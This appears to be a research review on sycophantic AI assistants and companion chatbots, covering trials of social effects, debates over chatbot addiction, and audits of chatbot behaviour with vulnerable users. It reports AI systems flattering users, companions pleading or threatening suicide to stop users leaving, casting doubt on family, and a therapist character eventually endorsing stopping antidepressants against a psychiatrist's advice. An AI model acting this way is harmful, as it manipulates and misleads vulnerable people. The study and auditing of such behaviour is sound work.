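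In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. The sycophantic assistant made them about one point more certain that they were right and half a point less willing to make amends. These smaller effects better indicate what would happen if the husband asked a chatbot about his quarrel with his wife over the Monday call. People know more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, so a chatbot's opinion probably influences them less. Participants still rated the sycophantic assistant's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

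The sycophantic assistant's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to discuss that person's view of the quarrel. This may be one reason its users were less willing to apologise. But the first experiment compared a reply that took the user's side with one that took the other person's side, so the difference combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Some of it may have come from people who changed their minds when told they were wrong.

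### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral assistant to separate these effects in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. All the assistants used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter, a second step removed any affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. A challenging assistant questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

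The first three studies looked at what people want from an assistant and how a single conversation affects them. In the first, 228 people said they wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher on understanding and validation, which people in the first study had preferred to get from someone close to them, but no higher on practical advice.

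In the third study, 592 people talked to the assistant and then said how they expected a conversation with a friend, relative or partner to go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected it to take slightly more effort to feel understood. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. This could spare a tired relative the conversation, but it could also mean that the husband never raises the subject with his wife.

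The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each. They chose from 16 topics in which uncritical support could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants kept no memory between conversations.

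The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Result in the sycophantic group | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
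| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more people felt understood by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that one may be wrong | No clear difference | 0.01 |

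People in the sycophantic group still slightly preferred friends and family for advice. They were also about a fifth of a point less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant. That difference is too small to notice in a single friend. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

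Ibrahim and colleagues think that satisfaction fell because the assistant came close to matching the people in participants' lives. Statistically, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounts for 41% of the effect. However, the researchers controlled which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, and someone who had a disappointing week with friends would probably have rated them lower on both understanding and satisfaction. The researchers had also listed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. People without an assistant filled in only the first and last surveys, so they provide no weekly comparison to rule out the possibility that the neutral assistant raised satisfaction slightly.

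The researchers also tested whether a sycophantic assistant turns people against those they quarrel with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng's team measured something slightly different from blame, but the result suggests that part of the effect in their earlier experiments came from the comparison assistant's criticism.

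### How the challenging assistant did

In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic assistant felt surer of their views than people with the challenging one, but not clearly surer than people with the neutral one. This again suggests that being challenged made people less certain, and that agreement did little to make them more certain.

People liked the challenging assistant less. They felt less understood by it, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other groups, and they were not clearly more likely to drop out. The bonus for finishing all 12 conversations probably kept some of them in the study, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes an assistant can switch to another one.

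In the fifth study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which. The sycophantic one was the assistant that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. Training a model on preferences like these would push it towards the sycophantic style, although almost half of the participants preferred a different assistant.

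### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked, and to use text or one of two voices. They didn't vary how sycophantic the assistant was, and every group used it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how participants' preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed between the start and end of the study.

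| Assigned topics | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell 10.3% | Rose 11.6% |
| Any topic | Fell 5.4% | Rose 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between personal and impersonal conversations is good evidence that practice confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do it again. This fits the change in advice seeking that Ibrahim's team found. The difference doesn't show harm, because people who find that something helps will also want more of it. The preferences people stated also may not match whom they later turned to.

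The trial's better-known findings, on loneliness, are harder to interpret. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than discussing topics of their choice, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Summarising the other results in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) reports that voice conversations seemed to ease loneliness at first but the benefit faded, and that heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally reliant on the chatbot and less sociable.

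The last of these findings doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, though many people cite it as proof. The researchers asked participants to talk to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, but some chose to talk for much longer. They may have done so because they were already lonely, so on this question the randomised trial provides no better evidence than a survey.

### Why companion users can look worse off

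Surveys of people who already use companions all have this problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and collected 464,687 messages from 237 of them for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Only 11.8% of those surveyed said that companionship was their main purpose, but 51% described their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", so people can evidently come to see a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one.

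More intensive users reported higher well-being overall, but people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. The researchers found this link with companionship whether they judged it by people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the chatbot or their conversations. In the survey, the link was stronger among people who were more willing to tell the chatbot personal things, even though confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the researchers suspect one reason is that a chatbot can't confide in return.

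A simpler explanation is that troubled people have more to tell. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. The finding about disclosure was also clear only when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, not by how they described their chatbot. Only about 130 people had chosen companionship as their main purpose.

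Selection means that the people who use something already differ from those who don't. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely and score 7 on a ten-point loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 3. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others get an AI companion, which lowers each user's score by half a point.

| | Lonely at the start | Not lonely at the start | Average loneliness afterwards |
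|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 100 people, now at 6.5 | 80 people, now at 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Everyone else | 100 people, still at 7 | 720 people, still at 3 | 3.5 |

A survey would find that companion users are more than a point lonelier than everyone else, even though the companion has made each of them less lonely. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. They adjusted for this and several other differences, but no survey can measure everything that leads a person to a chatbot. They acknowledge that their data can't establish cause.

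Their results also give little support to the hopeful view that companions make up for missing friends. If they did, having few friends should matter less to people who use them, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Surveying the same people twice can help to detect reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Pupils who were more depressed in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn, even allowing for how dependent they already were (a standardised effect of 0.10). Anxiety had a similar effect (0.08). The effect of dependence on later depression or anxiety was only 0.02, small enough to be due to chance.

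The pupils' motives help explain this. Distressed pupils more often used AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and pupils with these motives tended to become more dependent. Using AI for fun or information did not predict dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a similar pattern among young adults. Using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less.

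The Chinese study is weak evidence about today's companions, though. Both surveys date from 2022, when few pupils could have had long conversations with a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the study counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. An unmeasured factor, such as trouble at home, could also have caused both the distress and the later dependence. Even if distress comes first, chatbots may still do harm, just as reassuring a frightened child may prolong the fear.

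### When a companion relieves loneliness

Some experiments have found a benefit. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI companionship I psychological impacts* cites research in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In the best-known work, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, people felt less lonely after each conversation over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the improvement.

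Users say similar things. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika. Some felt supported and less lonely, and 3% reported that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey of current users can't confirm this, but it would be unreasonable to count only reports of harm. *Human 2.0?*, another review, describes Replika users who report that the app relieves loneliness and can become addictive.

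These findings are compatible with the longer trials. A lonely person may feel better an hour after a conversation because someone, or something, answered. Whether she has more friends months later depends on what she does with the relief. She might feel calm enough to ring her sister, or no longer feel the need to. In Ibrahim's trial, people with the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, so neither seems to have happened much within three weeks.

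Negative reinforcement also predicts relief after each conversation, so we can't tell from that relief whether a companion is helping someone recover or only keeping them coming back. Still, someone who is housebound and has nobody to call may benefit a good deal from a conversation that ends an hour of loneliness, even if they need another one tomorrow.

### Whether dependence on a chatbot is an addiction

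Some researchers think repeated chatbot use can become an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three types: escapist role-play, attachment to a chatbot as a companion, and endless pursuit of questions. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

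Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises a chatbot disorder. Both include gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's manual also includes gaming disorder. Vasiliu describes dependence on a chatbot as using it often and feeling a need for it, which need not involve losing control. Addiction would add loss of control, a need for increasing use, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. He concludes that problematic use may form a spectrum, but researchers haven't established a disorder.

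One patient in his review shows why the question is difficult. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on a celebrity he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Because he improved while still using the chatbot, his problems may have come more from what he used it for than from a need for the chatbot itself.

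Surveys that seem to show widespread addiction often measure something milder. Huang's team classed 17% of the Chinese pupils as dependent on AI in spring and 24% in autumn. Pupils rated five statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 4, "strongly agree", and any average above 2 counted as dependence. A pupil who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and be classed as dependent.

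Other questionnaires also measure ordinary reliance. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, gave 395 Chinese adults a questionnaire about using chatbots for information and everyday decisions as well as emotional support. They warn that a high score doesn't mean addiction. Socially anxious people scored higher, though less so if they felt well supported by friends and family. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that those who were more dependent on AI were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. One possible reason is that they were using it to get on with difficult work.

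*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found no agreed definition. Some researchers treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished between them. Most of the studies were one-time surveys, and more than half used university students. This evidence can't show how many people are addicted to chatbots, or whether addiction is the right word for any of them.

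The word "addiction" matters less to the comparison with families than it might seem. The girl who asks about the front door isn't addicted to her father, but his answers may still keep her asking. A functional analysis could show whether a chatbot's answers also keep users asking, whatever their diagnosis.

### From three weeks to several years

The trial gives no support for assuming that a fifth-of-a-point drop in social satisfaction over three weeks would become a three-point drop over a year. The shift in advice seeking appeared early and then persisted, and of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only feeling understood kept rising. Over a year, the effects could grow, level off or fade. Huang's team cite earlier research in which people's relationships with a chatbot weakened over time as they found it less appealing, although chatbots have improved much since then.

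The trial may also understate the effects of ordinary use. Memory makes some models more sycophantic, and the trial's assistants had none. Participants talked to them four times a week about topics from a list, not whenever they couldn't bear to wait. In ordinary use, the student with OCD might ask about her front door four times in an hour.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Each group in the trial had about 340 members. If one in a hundred had lost three points of satisfaction and everyone else had stayed the same, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.03, too little for the researchers to detect. A trial like this can measure slight effects on most people, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such effects still matter when hundreds of millions use these systems. That is a good reason to study them further, though a small fall in how people rate their social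 lives is much less serious than losing friends.

The researchers looked for people who were more easily affected, but the main results were no stronger among those with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This is some evidence against the common assumption that lonely people are at the greatest risk. But having few friends is different from having OCD, psychosis or a drinking problem, which could change the effect of an agreeable answer. Someone who takes every reassurance as a reason to ask again is responding differently from the average participant, not just more strongly.

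The trial didn't test the central claim about enabling, that support can keep a problem going. Some participants discussed neglecting their sleep or relying on unhealthy habits to cope, but the main results describe how they felt about the assistant and other people, not whether they slept more or gave up the habit. The trials therefore support the first half of the comparison with families better than the second. People like an agreeable helper, feel better after talking to it and become more willing to ask it again, but it is still unknown whether their original problem lasts longer as a result.

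A longer trial with vulnerable people would need care. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants who grow close to a chatbot during a study may grieve when they lose access to it. Researchers could avoid some of the danger by recruiting people who already rely on an assistant and giving half of them a less sycophantic version, so nobody would get a more flattering one than before. After a year, they could compare how often people in each group still drank, checked the door or stayed at home.

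## Companions that ask to be cared for: when the user becomes the caretaker

In the trials of repeated use, the chatbot supported the user. Some companions also send messages asking the user for support, claiming to be lonely or afraid that the user will leave. The user then becomes the helper, much like the wife whose husband pleads with her on Monday morning. This is closer to what codependency originally described than a chatbot's reassurance or flattery is.

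One young man in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT told it that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears. Beth Le Poire thought that drinkers' partners might similarly fear losing influence if the drinker recovered.

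### Sixteen people and their companions

The exchange is one of many that Chen and Hiniker (2026) collected for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* from 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. They came from seven countries, and ten were still in the relationship. Some used companion apps such as Replika, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers interviewed each person for about an hour about how the relationship had developed, any conflicts in it and how it had affected their life. Thirteen people then looked back through their chats and shared screenshots of moments such as a bedtime conversation.

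Chen and Hiniker group several of the companions' behaviours under "fostering co-dependency". The most direct was expressing needs. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did or was only using it. She swore that she loved it, but it responded as if it didn't believe her. The companion was seeking reassurance, which put her in the position of the father whose daughter keeps asking about the front door.

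Companions also presented themselves as irreplaceable. When a woman worried that she would still be single at college, her companion told her she would meet people and added, "you have me". She said this made the companion seem more like a person than a tool. Another woman's companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her, but that it would always support her. This is a mild example of casting doubt on family, since her parents may not have understood. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, gives a stronger example, in which a companion complained that parents ruin the fun and suggested running away.

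Affection could also depend on the user's effort. The woman whose parents opposed the concert said her companion blocked her after arguments until she won it back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay to continue.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companies design companions to keep users from leaving. The paywall is consistent with this conclusion, but the researchers studied conversations, not the companies' decisions, and a companion can behave possessively even if nobody planned it. Participants also chose which chats to share, and a few had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

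Other interviews suggest that caring for a companion is much less common than depending on one. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), 42 of 52 users relied heavily on an AI to manage their feelings. Only five described guilt over neglecting it or getting angry with it, and four described actions such as comforting it.

### What happens when someone says goodbye

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants found it hard to leave their companion apps. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. A man tried to give up Kindroid but went back because its characters' animated faces seemed so lifelike.

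In the worst case, a woman dated a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It insulted her, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companions on six popular apps resist a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, designed for mental wellness, produced none.

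In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, the companion expressed need by implying that the user's leaving would hurt it. These replies followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps. More often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. These were new conversations, though, and a companion might respond differently after months of daily use.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six randomly assigned replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

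| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time in the chat | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
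| Plea that it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint kept them longest and put nobody off. The plea kept them for the shortest time of the five and made them much more inclined to quit. A company that cared only about keeping users would therefore do better with an intriguing companion than a needy one.

That conclusion may not hold for long relationships. Guilt didn't explain why people in the experiment stayed, but De Freitas and colleagues had expected this because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they have just met. Results were the same whether the earlier chat lasted five minutes or fifteen, but they tested this only with the hint, and fifteen minutes is still very short. Even so, more than half of the people who wrote back after the plea replied politely. After repeated pleas, one participant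 assured the companion that it had been "more than enough". People who comfort a chatbot they have just met may well do more for one they have talked to every day for a year.

### Flattery, warmth and a relationship without an end

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) separate several easily confused traits in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They propose causes and harms for each but don't test them. Besides sycophancy, they describe unconditional amiability, which means liking the user whatever the user does. A third trait is the absence of a natural endpoint, because a companion doesn't age, move away or lose interest.

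The husband who wants a note about a fever could encounter these three traits separately. A sycophantic assistant agrees that his manager is a tyrant. An unconditionally amiable one might refuse to write the note but stay friendly after he swears at it. If the relationship has no natural endpoint, he can keep coming back to the assistant for as long as he likes.

Knox and colleagues worry that constant amiability, though it looks harmless compared with sycophancy, may leave people with less reason to change because they never face disapproval. Relatives who take CRAFT training also learn to be warm, but they withhold attention when the drinker has been drinking.

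Neediness, which Knox and colleagues call high attachment anxiety, is a separate trait that can occur alongside sycophancy without any amiability. The woman who swore her love every morning could count on her companion to take her side in a quarrel with her boyfriend. But when they role-played a lecture, with the companion as the professor, it fixated on the male student beside her. A test for excessive agreement would miss the second behaviour because the companion was accusing her.

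### Training, product design and the character's script

Preference training is a likely source of sycophancy, although some sycophancy appears earlier in training. But preference training can't explain why a relationship with a companion has no end, because the company decides whether to keep the account open, save the history and send messages when the user is away. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed the chatbot Grok and found relationship levels, rewards for regular use and push notifications that continued sexual scenes. A company can add all of these without retraining the model.

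A chatbot's amiability can come from its designers' intentions or from training. Knox and colleagues note that the designers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot, intended it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". People who rate answers for training may also prefer warm ones, in which case training would produce some of the same warmth even if the designers had not intended it.

A companion's neediness often comes from written instructions that tell the model what character to play. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* says that in July 2025 an X user posted what they said were the instructions for Ani, one of Grok's companions. These described Ani as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship and told it to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for Ani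 and other characters, which makes such a leak plausible.

Users also write scripts for their companions. A woman interviewed for The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) told ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and be "dominant, possessive and protective". When a companion like hers becomes jealous, it is following instructions that the user can change. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had less control, because she hadn't written its character and didn't know the book.

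Some needy behaviour may be unscripted. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction and online talk about jealous lovers, and a model playing a partner may imitate it. Training on how long users stay could also reward clinging, although the farewell experiment suggests that it would favour other tactics. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the manipulative farewells came from training or from developers' instructions. Flourish avoids them, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to identify the cause. Researchers could learn more by running the same model with and without a character's script and comparing its replies to a goodbye.

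### Whether codependency is the right word

The concept of codependency draws attention to how caring for another can harm the caregiver, and a user who cares for a chatbot can neglect sleep and friendships. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion that her boyfriend was her "boy best friend" because it reacted jealously to the truth. When she visited him, it sent messages to her phone asking why she wasn't with it. Her experience resembles the self-sacrifice and suppressed emotion in the usual definitions of codependency.

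The reversal also restores a missing part of the double loop, because the helper is now a person who can learn from relief. When the user reassures the companion, its pleading messages stop for a while and the user feels better. That relief makes the user likely to reassure it sooner next time. The companion's half of the loop is still missing, because the model usually doesn't learn from being comforted.

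The word "codependency" is misleading in other ways. The wife's help matters because it can prolong drinking that may kill her husband. An AI companion has no drinking problem to prolong and, on most accounts, no needs for the user to meet. If caring for it prolongs a problem, that problem is the user's own, such as isolation or lost sleep. "Co" also suggests that the user and the companion depend on each other, but it is the company behind the companion that depends on the user for income.

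The disputed history of the word "codependency" is another reason to use it cautiously, since the word encouraged therapists to look for the fault in the wife. Chen and Hiniker avoid much of this problem by using the word to describe what companions do, not a type of user. They didn't measure codependency in their participants, so their study can't show that people with a particular personality are drawn to needy chatbots.

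Refusing a companion is also much safer than it is for someone like Ms. Jasper to refuse her husband, who might hit her. A user can often press a button to replace an unwelcome reply with a new one, but doing so can still be unpleasant. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed one person who sometimes comforted the companion when it begged not to be abandoned, and at other times pressed the button but then felt bad about erasing what it had said.

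Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, use the term "emotional dependence" rather than "codependency" for an excessive attachment that continues despite distress. They analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, written between 2017 and 2021. Some users put what they took to be Replika's needs above their own. One felt extreme guilt for having "raised" a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. "Emotional dependence" describes this user better than "codependency" because it doesn't imply that Replika depended on them too. The posts also show that companions were asking for care before ChatGPT existed.

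### People who value being needed

Some users like caring for a companion. Laestadius and colleagues found people who felt valued because Replika seemed to need them, and one who wrote that they and Replika helped each other get through the day. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that Replika users both give and receive empathy and affection. By contrast, in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, one user praised a chatbot for never asking for anything in return. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

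A small experiment suggests that caring for a chatbot can do some good. *Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of a chatbot called Vincent, one that looked after people and one that told them its own problems. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *How chatbots could train our mental condition*, 67 people without specific mental problems talked to Vincent for a few minutes a day over two weeks. Self-compassion rose in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only among those who cared for Vincent. This doesn't establish that caring worked better than being cared for, because such a difference between groups can easily arise by chance. But the study does count against assuming that listening to a chatbot's problems must be harmful.

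Vincent asked for little, and the experiment ended after two weeks. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it and wanted to be sure it could go on without them. They also describe the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. Their owners' caretaking was then complete, while the woman who swore her love every morning could never finish hers.

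## Supporting without giving way: audits, redesigned assistants and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Testers can easily recognise a companion's plea not to leave from a single message, but they need a longer conversation to find harmful reassurance. If a user keeps asking whether the front door is locked, the companion's fifth answer may read exactly like its first. Developers then have to change the fifth answer while still supporting the user through the fear.

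### Playing a worried user for ten turns

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. One language model plays a vulnerable user, a chatbot replies, and another model scores the replies. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and a strong fear of abandonment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement or help with something risky. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for 810 in total.

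One simulated user with OCD asks for guarantees that a feared event won't happen, and asks again whenever the doubt returns. Another wants help making checking rituals more efficient. A third tells the chatbot how calming its answers are and gradually implies needing to come back to it whenever they feel anxious.

The scoring model gave each conversation 13 scores from 1 to 10. One rated concerning behaviour in general, and others rated flattery, encouraging dependence and taking part in reassurance loops. On the reassurance scale, a chatbot scores 1 if it combines sympathy with gentle encouragement to face the fear or get help. It scores 10 if it strongly and repeatedly reinforces the loop, for instance by telling someone with OCD that they are completely safe.

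General concern rose as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. Chatbots behaved worse with vulnerable users than with simulated healthy adults who had the same aims. But OCD produced the least concern of the five vulnerabilities, and reassurance produced the least of the six aims. Conversations about OCD became more worrying mainly when the user wanted to rely on the chatbot or improve a ritual.

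This counts against the idea that chatbots fail worst when users seek reassurance, and they may handle it fairly well. However, a scale that runs up to "clearly harmful" is better suited to rating a chatbot that encourages someone to give up sleep than one that says a door is probably locked. When the researchers separated the kinds of harm, the OCD conversations leaned towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance, so the problem was of the expected kind but mild. A ten-turn conversation also can't show whether someone asks for reassurance more often over a period of months.

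Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the least concern and Grok 4 the most. Newer versions mostly did better than older ones, except for Grok. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still below the 3.0 that the next-best chatbot received in the original test.

In a further experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot had given a clearly concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than they otherwise would have. This modest effect makes sense because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so one safer reply makes another a little more likely.

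The words "clinically validated" in the title rest mainly on a check in which 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the scoring model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the model was about as good a judge as one more doctor, but the doctors often disagreed. None of those who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the model more closely than the doctors did.

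The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often real people encounter these failures. The researchers tested the underlying models without the consumer products' memory or extra safeguards.

### A warning that wore off

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes much longer conversations, which a researcher conducted by hand for two American consumer organisations, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. The researcher posed as an adult who was unhappy with their antidepressants and their psychiatrist, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular Character.AI characters (four therapists and a psychiatrist).

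When the user first suggested stopping the medication, one of the therapist characters asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Sixteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery in deciding to stop. It then recommended a doctor's supervision again, but by about the hundredth message it had given its own plan for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

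The psychiatrist character held out for longer. It gave in more than 90 messages after its first warning, and also provided a plan.

Two characters out of five, with one conversation each, can't show how common this is. The user kept returning to the subject, but mostly with remarks any discouraged patient might make, such as wanting to go back to how things were before. The therapist character wavered, like the wife who refuses on three Mondays and phones on the fourth. As Hengesbach and Winters point out, OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists this among the problems the company was working on.

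A test that scored only the first reply about stopping the medication would have passed both characters. Single-reply tests are better suited to other questions. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to find out which treatments they recommend to clinicians, relatives and patients. The researchers used no answer key because experts often disagree about the right treatment. Their audit can show what a model recommends to someone with OCD. But every question began a new conversation, so the audit can't show whether the model follows its own advice when that person asks about the door for the fifth time.

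### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. One aim was to reduce emotional reliance, which the company defined as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That was about 1.2 million people at the time. The table shows how the model's replies to such users changed.

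| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke the guidelines |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The rise from 50% to 97% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, and almost any different model would do somewhat better on those. The clinicians' ratings are more persuasive because people made them, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All three measures show improvement, but they all come from OpenAI, and because they count replies, they can't show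 whether users became less reliant.

OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in tests of long conversations involving requests about suicide and self-harm. It gave no separate figure for emotional reliance in long conversations.

The definition also wouldn't cover the student who asks about her front door, because she has friends, isn't attached to the chatbot and wouldn't say she prefers it to people. A model could score very well on emotional reliance and still answer her question every night.

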